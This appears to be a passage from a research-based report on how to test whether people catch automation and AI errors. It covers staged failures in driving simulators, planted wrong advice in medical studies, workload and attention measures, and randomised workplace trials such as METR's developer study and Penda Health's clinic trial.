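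Testers of automated cars have to make the system fail while someone is using it, in a simulator or on a closed track, because they can't insert an old case into a live drive. For a car like the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes, they might have a driver use cruise control at 70 mph in a simulator, then place a stopped lorry ahead that the cruise control will ignore. They would record when the lorry first became visible, when the driver looked at it and braked, and whether she stopped in time. On a track, they would use a soft dummy vehicle, with a second person able to brake.

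How long the driver has been cruising makes a difference. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

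In one experiment, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than people using automation whose reliability changed. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions. The experiment is old and used an undemanding simulator, but it suggests that pilot tests should stage failures after a long uneventful stretch and give users the other tasks they have at work, because a ten-minute demonstration with nothing else to do shows people at their best.

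The result also matters for how testers schedule planted errors. If a hospital planted ten wrong marks on Monday and none for the rest of the week, nurses might stay alert because the tool seemed erratic. Planting the errors at random times, at a steady average rate, avoids this.

Only the first staged failure is a real surprise. A driver who has just met one stopped lorry will look for the next, so each participant yields one good observation. Using one observation per participant avoids clustering but keeps samples small. Even if all 20 drivers in a test brake in time, as many as 14% of all drivers might not, at the 95% confidence level. Participants in a simulator also tend to expect something to go wrong. Testers can reduce this expectation by running several sessions without a failure and randomly choosing the session in which it occurs.

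Testers can stage an AI agent's failures in a copy of the user's files, which serves as the simulator. For example, they can have the agent ask permission to delete a folder that the project needs, and make the command do nothing if the user approves. This is safer than waiting for a real mistake. Unlike a driver, the user can also encounter several different failures in a week without the test becoming obvious.

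### Doctors given wrong advice

Most recent experiments with planted AI errors have tested doctors. In a well-known early one, Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) used a similar approach to study false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and in some of them the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that wasn't there. Both studies split the results by experience:

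| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Scans without an aneurysm rated as unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans, with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

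The mammography figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, which warns against applying them directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong on 12 of 40 cases, much more often than a real tool would be. In the aneurysm study, each percentage rests on 30 readings, presumably from three people, since the nine readers were in three groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune.

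Training people to use AI doesn't remove the effect of bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

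The harm on the affected cases was probably larger, because the average includes three cases with good advice. If those three were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Still, the trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title implies, because it compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without AI. A doctor who recognised and ignored every error would still have scored lower than a colleague with correct advice, because the colleague had more help. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from missing help rather than misplaced trust.

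AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which a team led by Yan Chen had ten readers examine mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The 60 test cases included the tool's own errors, with 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something suspicious. Such errors were far more frequent in the test than in practice. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

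False alarms did not mislead these readers. On the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked, they gave the right answer more often with AI (39%) than without (21%). Perhaps a false alarm is easier to catch than a missed cancer because it marks a specific spot for the reader to check. If so, a wrong "routine" on a referral letter is more dangerous than a wrong "urgent" because it delays care and is harder to catch. The aneurysm study shows that false alarms can mislead inexperienced readers, so a pilot test should plant both false alarms and misses.

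Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI advice, but how much varies. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to family doctors, judged skin conditions with AI. When the AI gave a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%. Experienced doctors' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred more to wrong advice. But the doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A hospital that exempts senior staff from the test would therefore be relying on a resistance to error that depends on when the system shows its answer.

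Researchers can also use planted errors to test remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

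The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other language models to spot than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which those models may share because they learn from similar text. The traffic light might then show green on the natural errors that matter most. A team that tests an automatic warning should use the system's own errors wherever it can.

### Vigilance, trust and consent

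Planting errors may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A nurse who finds two wrong marks in a morning will read the next letters more carefully, and airports plant threats partly for this reason. Just announcing the test could have a similar effect, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

To test whether planted errors make nurses more careful, the hospital could start planting them for ten randomly chosen nurses in the first week and for the other ten in the third. During the first two weeks, it would compare how long the two groups spend on ordinary letters and how often they open attachments. If the nurses with planted errors are more careful, their catch rate overestimates what nurses will catch once planting stops. The rate is still a fair estimate if the hospital keeps planting errors after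 the pilot, as airports do, and the extra care is then a benefit.

Too many planted errors can also make a good tool seem unreliable. If the tool is wrong on 1% of letters and the hospital plants errors in another 5%, nurses see six times as many errors as they would in normal use. They may reasonably start to reject correct marks, and Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could cause underreliance. A low planting rate limits this effect. In the debriefing, the hospital should tell nurses exactly how many errors it planted and how often the tool was wrong on its own. Afterwards, it can check whether nurses reject more correct marks than they did before the pilot.

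Immediate feedback teaches best, but Buser and colleagues note that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that nothing in it was planted. A nurse who learns that a suspicious mark wasn't planted could similarly conclude that the mark must be right. With old letters and invented patients, nothing is lost by delaying feedback until the end of the shift, or until the end of the pilot if nurses are likely to warn each other.

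Planting errors also involves deception, and staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Hunter and colleagues list anxiety, low morale and a switch to unmonitored AI tools among the possible results. But testers can tell staff that errors will be planted and hide only which ones they are. All 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had given written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case. Each had encountered only about eight in nine months, though, so nurses who encounter ten in a month may well notice some.

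Because consent to an employer is never entirely free, nurses should be able to withdraw without telling their manager, and managers should not have access to individual results or questionnaire codes. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and European rules require retraining for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level. With only ten planted errors per person, a hospital has no statistical basis for rewarding, penalising or retraining individual nurses. The hospital should use the results to fix the tool, the screen or the training, and tell the nurses this before they agree to take part.

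## Measuring workload and attention during the task

A nurse who misses a planted error may have been too busy to read the letter, or so bored that her mind wandered. The hospital would need a different remedy for each problem, and her own account may not show which it was. A NASA-TLX workload rating covers a whole task, so an hour that was quiet except for five frantic minutes can get a moderate score. People also misjudge their own state. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, citing a study of drivers on long, monotonous trips. Testers therefore also measure workload and attention while people are working.

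### Adding a second task

The detection response task (DRT) measures how much attention a person has to spare by giving them a small extra task. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for drivers, *Detection-response task (DRT) for assessing attentional effects of cognitive load in driving* (2016), specifies a light or vibration that comes on at random intervals of three to five seconds and lasts at most one second. The driver responds by pressing a button worn on one finger. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal counts as a hit. Slower presses and more misses than in a baseline drive indicate a higher mental load.

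In *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, Young, Hsieh and Seaman tested the vibrating version against a known change in load. Participants heard a series of digits and repeated either the latest one or, in a harder task, the one before it, which required holding one more digit in memory. The harder task slowed their button presses by an average of 90 milliseconds in the laboratory (16 people) and 135 milliseconds on the road (15 people). The miss rate rose by 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

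A harder visual search did not slow the button presses, although each search took 5.4 seconds instead of 1.6. Young and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because they wanted to measure only mental load. But it also means the DRT can miss a driver who looks away for too long. ISO gives the example of someone who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little mental effort but could greatly increase the risk of a crash.

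The equipment is simple, and ten minutes can be enough to measure one person. With a signal every four seconds on average, ten minutes give 150 responses. If single response times have a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds, the difference between two ten-minute blocks has a margin of error of about

1.96 × 150 × √(2/150) = 34 milliseconds

if the responses are independent. A slowdown of 90 milliseconds would be clearly visible.

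However, the extra task can disturb the main one. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers held their speed less steadily when they also had to answer signals. ISO also warns that button presses may be slower during tasks that need one or more manual inputs per second, whatever the mental load. The hospital could therefore use the DRT while nurses read letters but not while they type.

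The signals may also keep people alert, which makes the DRT a doubtful measure of boredom. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) used the DRT and heart measures to compare manual and partly automated driving in 71 people, and found no difference. This is evidence against the idea that automation quickly leaves drivers with too little to do, but it seems to have been a mild test. The group's 2024 paper, which appears to describe the same drives, reports that the drivers were new to the technology and had a researcher beside them, and that the analysis covered 18 minutes in each mode. Someone who has commuted with the system for a year may be much less alert.

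### Where people look

An eye tracker uses a camera to work out where a person is looking. Testers mark areas on the screen, such as the letter, its attachment and the AI's answer, and add up the time the person spends looking at each. An eye tracker can show whether a nurse looked at an attachment, while the hospital's log shows only that she opened it.

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a Vienna master's thesis, used this method to see whether people checked an AI's instructions. Eighteen people mixed coloured water on a laboratory machine while wearing a Microsoft HoloLens 2, an augmented reality headset that tracks the eyes. The headset displayed a chat with an AI assistant next to a correct manual. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps, and 11 people followed at least one of them.

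| Group, first task | Time on the chat | Time on the manual | Manual's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong instruction (11 people) | 365 s | 333 s | 48% |
| Followed none (7 people) | 291 s | 289 s | 50% |

The people who made the mistakes spent slightly longer on the correct manual, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all 18 people, time on the manual did not predict how many wrong instructions a person followed. People can look at the right page without noticing the contradiction, and Rejc counted them as overreliant if they checked the manual but still followed the wrong instruction.

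Gaze was more closely related to trust. People who trusted the AI more looked longer at the chat (a correlation of 0.33) and less at the manual (−0.33). The reported significance levels fit 54 independent observations, but the data came from 18 people who each did three tasks, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. In Rejc's other experiment, where the assistant was accurate, trust and gaze were not significantly related among the 18 people who used it.

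Earlier research on automation found the opposite: people who trusted the system more looked at it less. Rejc attributes the difference to the task. People in the earlier research were supervising a machine, so a long look meant suspicion, whereas people here were using the chat for help. That is plausible, and it means a pilot team can't assume that a long look means the same thing in its own test as in another study.

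Total looking time is also a crude measure, because slow workers look longer at everything. Testers would learn more by checking, for each planted error, whether the user looked at the line that contradicts it before acting. A nurse who never looks at the attachment may need more time or a reminder, while one who looks and still misses the problem may need a clearer display or more training.

### Heart, pupil and brain signals

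Evaluators can record body signals without giving participants an extra task. Under mental load, the heart tends to beat faster and with less variation in the time between beats. A common measure of this variation, RMSSD, is the square root of the mean squared difference between successive gaps between heartbeats. If four gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and RMSSD is √(8,600/3) = 54 milliseconds. The pupils also widen under load. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As load increases, slow theta waves usually strengthen and alpha waves weaken.

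*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (2019) reports a significant link with workload in 76% of tests for heart measures, 73% for EEG and 67% for eye measures. Like the figures for SAGAT and SPAM, these percentages are probably too high, and they don't show how large the changes were. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress* (2021) gives the size of the changes between low-stress and high-stress driving in standard deviations, and *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity* (2025) does the same for EEG, citing a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 people.

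| Signal | Average change | Equipment | Main difficulty in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | +0.42 | Electrodes on the skin | Physical effort also raises it |
| RMSSD | −0.06 (no detectable change) | The same | One misread beat distorts it |
| Pupil size | +0.46 | Eye tracker | Light changes it more easily than thought does |
| EEG theta | +0.68 | Electrodes on the scalp | Fatigue and surprise also raise it |
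| EEG alpha | −0.25 | The same | Blinks and movement add noise |

Even the larger changes are too small to judge a person's state reliably from a single reading. If readings are normally distributed, a change of 0.42 means a random high-stress reading exceeds a random low-stress one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results also vary with the task. In a 2025 laboratory experiment on multitasking, *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, theta rose by only 0.20.

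Heart activity and EEG can be recorded outside the laboratory. Lohani and colleagues recorded both on real highways, on four visits per driver. Test-retest reliability was 0.96 for EEG alpha, 0.80 for heart rate, 0.72 for RMSSD and 0.69 for DRT response time. High reliability doesn't show that a signal measures what it is meant to. The different measures barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.03 between drivers' heart rate and EEG alpha, so averaging them into one workload score would make little sense.

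The recordings also took work, since the researchers applied gel electrodes and inspected all the heart data by eye. The drivers at least stayed seated. *Human Mental Workload* (2022) stresses that heart measures reflect mental load only if physical effort stays roughly constant, so they are unsuitable for a nurse who walks between desks.

Pupil size is harder to use in the field. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Cardiac Efficiency as a Potential Marker of Firefighter Expertise* (2026) found clear differences between groups of firefighters in heart measures but none in pupil measures, probably because of changing light and head movements. Pupil size is easier to use in an office, but testers still need to control screen brightness. *Beyond visual comfort* (2026) found no significant difference in pupil measures between two levels of office lighting, but it did not measure screen brightness,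 so it could not fully separate the effects of room light and screen light.

Measuring body signals is rarely worth the effort in a pilot test in an office. It makes more sense in a cockpit simulator, where people sit still in steady light and an extra button-pressing task could interfere with flying.

### Taking back control

For automation that hands control back to a person, testers can measure the response itself. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the critical event if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Comparisons within studies show some of the reasons:

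| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual warning (few studies) | −1.41 s |
| Long instead of short time available | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

Drivers who have more time to take over use it, for example to check their mirrors, so a slow takeover doesn't necessarily mean the driver was unprepared. The last row shows how much faster drivers respond once a takeover no longer surprises them, so a team shouldn't average first and later takeovers together.

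The effect of traffic is less clear. In the few studies Zhang and colleagues could compare, other traffic added about half a second to takeover time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter times in heavier traffic. Perhaps traffic gives drivers more to check but also makes some situations more urgent. A pilot test should therefore use the traffic its drivers will meet.

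A mentally demanding task had no clear effect on takeover time. However, 486 of the 520 mean times came from tests in which the car issued a takeover request, which can draw a daydreaming driver's attention back to the road. The result therefore doesn't show that daydreaming is harmless when a car fails without warning and the driver has to notice the problem.

Mean response times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose drivers take 2.5 seconds to respond on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. If they have 4 seconds, about 8% will respond too late, assuming a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of response times. The mean can also make results look better than they are because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it leaves out people who never react. Testers should report how many people never reacted,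 along with the slowest times.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. A driver who swerves into the next lane after one second, without checking the mirror, has a shorter takeover time than one who checks first. Testers should therefore also record the hardest braking, the sharpest sideways acceleration and the smallest time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres from a stopped lorry, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

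Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues argue that simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even if the measured times are inaccurate. So a company can use a simulator to choose between two warnings, but it needs a test track to find out whether four seconds are enough.

### What to record beside the signal

Pupil size and EEG can both change for reasons other than workload. A nurse's pupils may widen because a letter is difficult, the screen is dark, she is worried about the patient or she has just had coffee. *Contextual decoupling in color preference* (2026) also lists uncertainty among the causes of pupil changes. According to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* (2022), theta waves in the EEG rise with sleepiness as well as with load, so a higher theta reading late in a shift could mean that the work is too hard or that the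 nurse is tired.

A comparison condition rules out some of these explanations. The hospital could first give nurses similar old letters with and without phone calls to answer, under the same lighting and at the same time of day. If a signal changes between these two known loads, the hospital can use it to compare the old and new screens, with half the nurses starting on each. A signal that doesn't change is useless for that comparison.

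It also needs a task result, because less load isn't always better. Suppose nurses do the DRT while using a new screen:

| DRT responses | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | As many or more | The screen saves effort |
| Faster | Fewer | Nurses check less |
| Slower | More | Nurses check more carefully |
| Slower | Fewer | The screen gets in the way |

A team with only the DRT results would treat the first two rows as the same success.

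### Cameras that watch the operator

Cameras can monitor attention for a whole shift without requiring the operator to wear electrodes or press a button. They can detect closed eyes, a head turned away, or long looks at a phone, like those of the operator in the Tempe crash. The rule for when to issue a warning matters as much as the camera. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, let a driver restart the count toward a warning by glancing at the road.

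No such rule solves the problem of a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. Stojmenova and Sodnik distinguish distraction by outside events from distraction by a driver's own thoughts. A camera that tracks gaze detects the second kind poorly. Testers can measure how much this matters by staging hazards on a track and counting those a driver misses while the camera rates the driver attentive.

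Constant filming also intrudes on workers. A camera that films a worker's face for eight hours records private calls and crying as well as attention. Body signals can reveal even more. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) lists sleep deprivation, mental-health conditions and alcohol among the influences on pupil size, and a heart recording could reveal an illness the worker hasn't told anyone about.

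How much monitoring is justified depends on how much harm an unnoticed lapse could do and whether a less intrusive test would detect it. If an operator supervising an experimental car on public roads stops paying attention, someone could die within seconds, so continuous monitoring is reasonable. The hospital has less reason to monitor continuously, because planted errors already show whether nurses catch mistakes. It could limit eye tracking to a few sessions with volunteers and old letters.

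Employers can reduce the intrusion by having the camera software delete the video and keep only the time and length of each look away. But then nobody can check whether the software measured those looks correctly. As a compromise, employers can keep a small random sample of video with the operators' consent, have people outside the operators' management compare it with the software's measurements, and then delete it. Operators should know beforehand what triggers a report and who will read it. As with planted errors, any extra care operators take while on camera may fade if the company removes the cameras after the pilot test.

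## Trials in ordinary work: comparison groups and long follow-up

The hospital now has several ways to find out how nurses use the tool, but it still doesn't know whether they sort letters better with it than without it.

Suppose the nurses were right on 82% of letters in January, before the tool arrived, and on 88% in March, when they were using it. The tool may have caused the rise, but family doctors may also have written clearer letters in March, or the nurses may have taken more care because they knew managers were following the pilot. If the hospital chose this clinic because January had gone unusually badly, March would probably have been better even without the tool.

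A comparison group goes through the same months without the tool. Suppose similar clinics without it also started at 82% and reached 86% in March. The best estimate of the tool's effect is then (88 − 82) − (86 − 82) = 2 points instead of 6. This assumes that both sets of clinics would have changed equally without the tool, which is doubtful if the hospital gave it to the clinics with the most enthusiastic managers. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the tool.

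### What to randomise

| What chance decides | Main advantage | What ruins it |
|---|---|---|
| Which letters show the tool's mark | Differences between nurses cancel out | Nurses apply what they learn from the tool to the other letters |
| Which nurses get the tool | Each nurse can settle into one way of working | Colleagues share the tool or its answers |
| Which clinics get the tool | Sharing within a clinic does no harm | There are few clinics, and they differ a lot |
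| Whether a nurse works with or without the tool first, before everyone swaps (a crossover) | Each nurse works both ways for weeks at a time | Nurses carry over what they learned or forgot |
| When each clinic starts (a stepped wedge) | Every clinic gets the tool in the end | A model update arrives while clinics are switching over |

When nurses in the comparison group get access to the tool through colleagues, the trial underestimates its benefit. For example, if the tool raises accuracy by 8 points but a quarter of the comparison group's letters are also run through it, the hospital will measure a gain of about 6 points. To detect this smaller gain as reliably, the hospital needs 1/0.75² = 1.8 times as many letters. Randomising whole clinics avoids this problem but requires even more letters, because letters from one clinic resemble each other, as repeated decisions by one nurse do.

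A crossover trial can understate or overstate a tool's benefit if using the tool changes how well people later work without it. Suppose nurses are right on 80% of letters without the tool and 88% with it, a benefit of 8 points. Half of them start with the tool, and it teaches them to open attachments, so they reach 84% when they later work without it. The average without the tool is then 82%, and the measured benefit is only 6 points. If the tool instead makes them careless and they drop to 76% without it, the average is 78%, and the measured benefit rises to 10 points because the nurses have become worse at unaided work. Randomising letters carries the same risk, so a trial of either kind should also compare nurses' unaided performance with their performance before they first used the tool.

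In a stepped-wedge trial, the clinics still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison group. The hospital has to compare clinics within the same month, or any general improvement over the year will look like an effect of the tool.

### A trial that randomised tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had contributed to their software projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, participants could use any AI tool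 or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without more work getting done. Listing the jobs before the coin flip prevented this common problem.

| | Change in time per job when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
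| Participants' forecast | −24% |
| Participants' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The times participants logged for each job contradicted their overall impression. A company that had only asked them at the end whether AI saved time would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The slowdown is less certain than the gap between participants' impressions and their recorded times. With only 16 participants, the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, so they may have lost some of the time learning it. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this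 one.

### When people won't work without the tool

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%).

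METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks, and one described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

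METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the raw figures probably understate the gain. However, developers who now seldom write code by hand may have become slower at it, which would inflate the measured gain.

Agents also make it hard to define the time spent on each job, because a developer can start an agent on one job and work on another while it runs. Randomising developers instead of jobs would let METR compare a whole month's work, but people who refuse to give up AI for one job are unlikely to give it up for a month. METR is considering shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments, as well as fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

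The substitutes for a trial have produced much larger numbers:

- A researcher at METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The colleagues came out 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound, because people give agents the jobs that suit them, including some that they would otherwise not have bothered to do.
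- In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impression and record, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

A hospital can avoid much of this trouble by running its comparison at the start, when nurses still know how to work without the tool and don't mind doing so. After a year of general use, the hospital may not find anyone willing to join the comparison group.

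### A trial that randomised clinicians

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide much of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's trial of AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to change their decision.

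In each of 15 clinics, half of the clinicians were randomly assigned to receive the tool. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and 49 without it handled 18,990. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849, slightly more than the sum of the two groups.) A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which group a visit came from, looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

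| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the later period, this meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

Penda changed the tool substantially before the trial. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda made the new version run automatically. The original plan was for the tool to check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The final version runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also made the tool more lenient about incomplete patient histories,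 because clinicians would have learned to ignore red alerts if they saw too many.

More changes followed during the trial. In the first month, staff who shadowed clinicians found that the tool responded too slowly under real load, and engineers cut the average response time to below three seconds. From March, Penda added coaching. Respected colleagues gave weekly feedback, and each clinician learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

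The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert started at 35% to 40% in both groups. It fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Penda could calculate the figure for the second group because it ran AI Consult on their notes without showing them the results.

The later changes seem to have mattered, but the trial can't show how much the coaching contributed, because the tool got faster, Penda adjusted the alerts, clinicians gained experience and coaching began, all within a few weeks. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so chance may account for some of the growth. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach a random half of the clinicians who had the tool. Whatever the cause, a pilot that stopped after the first month would have detected no reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors.

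The panel judged only the notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the notes more than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 38% of patients answered. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, chose the panel and helped write the paper, but random assignment and a panel that didn't know which group each visit came from limited the room for bias.

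Clinicians in both groups worked side by side, so those with the tool may have passed on some of what they learned from it to colleagues without it. That would have made the measured benefit smaller than the real one. Korom and colleagues left out 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups, mostly at shift changes.

### People alone, the system alone, or both

Comparing nurses with and without a tool doesn't show whether the tool would do better on its own. Two meta-analyses have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

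| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 comparisons, 106 experiments | 1,955 comparisons, 420 papers |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The differences are in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

The update is less solid than its size suggests. Only 171 of its comparisons include the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The update also leaves out work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, so many of the models in it are probably old.

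In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better on average than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. When sorting bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the scores were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a better model will often make the person's veto less valuable.

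*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* is a counterexample, since people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. It estimates that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average and the much weaker Llama model by 16. Its users could question the model and check its work, whereas in nearly all the 2024 experiments people received the AI's input and then made the final choice. In the 2026 data, results were also better when people and AI divided the work. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results, but the arrangement seems worth testing, for example by having the tool sort typed letters by itself while nurses handle those with attachments.

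The hospital can compare all three with only two groups of nurses if it copies Penda's silent mode. One group works with the tool, and the other works without it while the tool marks the same letters without showing the nurses its results. Specialists then determine the right answers for a random sample of letters from both groups. If the tool alone does as well as the nurses with the tool, the hospital should still compare the kinds of mistakes each makes before it removes the nurses.

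### What changes over the months

A short trial mostly measures beginners, who may be curious or suspicious and often check the system more than they will later. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten drove a Volvo that could keep its distance from the car ahead and stay in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using both functions, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. A one-day test would have missed this change. With ten people in one model of car, the result can't be used as a rate for drivers in general. The drivers also chose when to switch the system on, so they may have learned to use it on easier roads.

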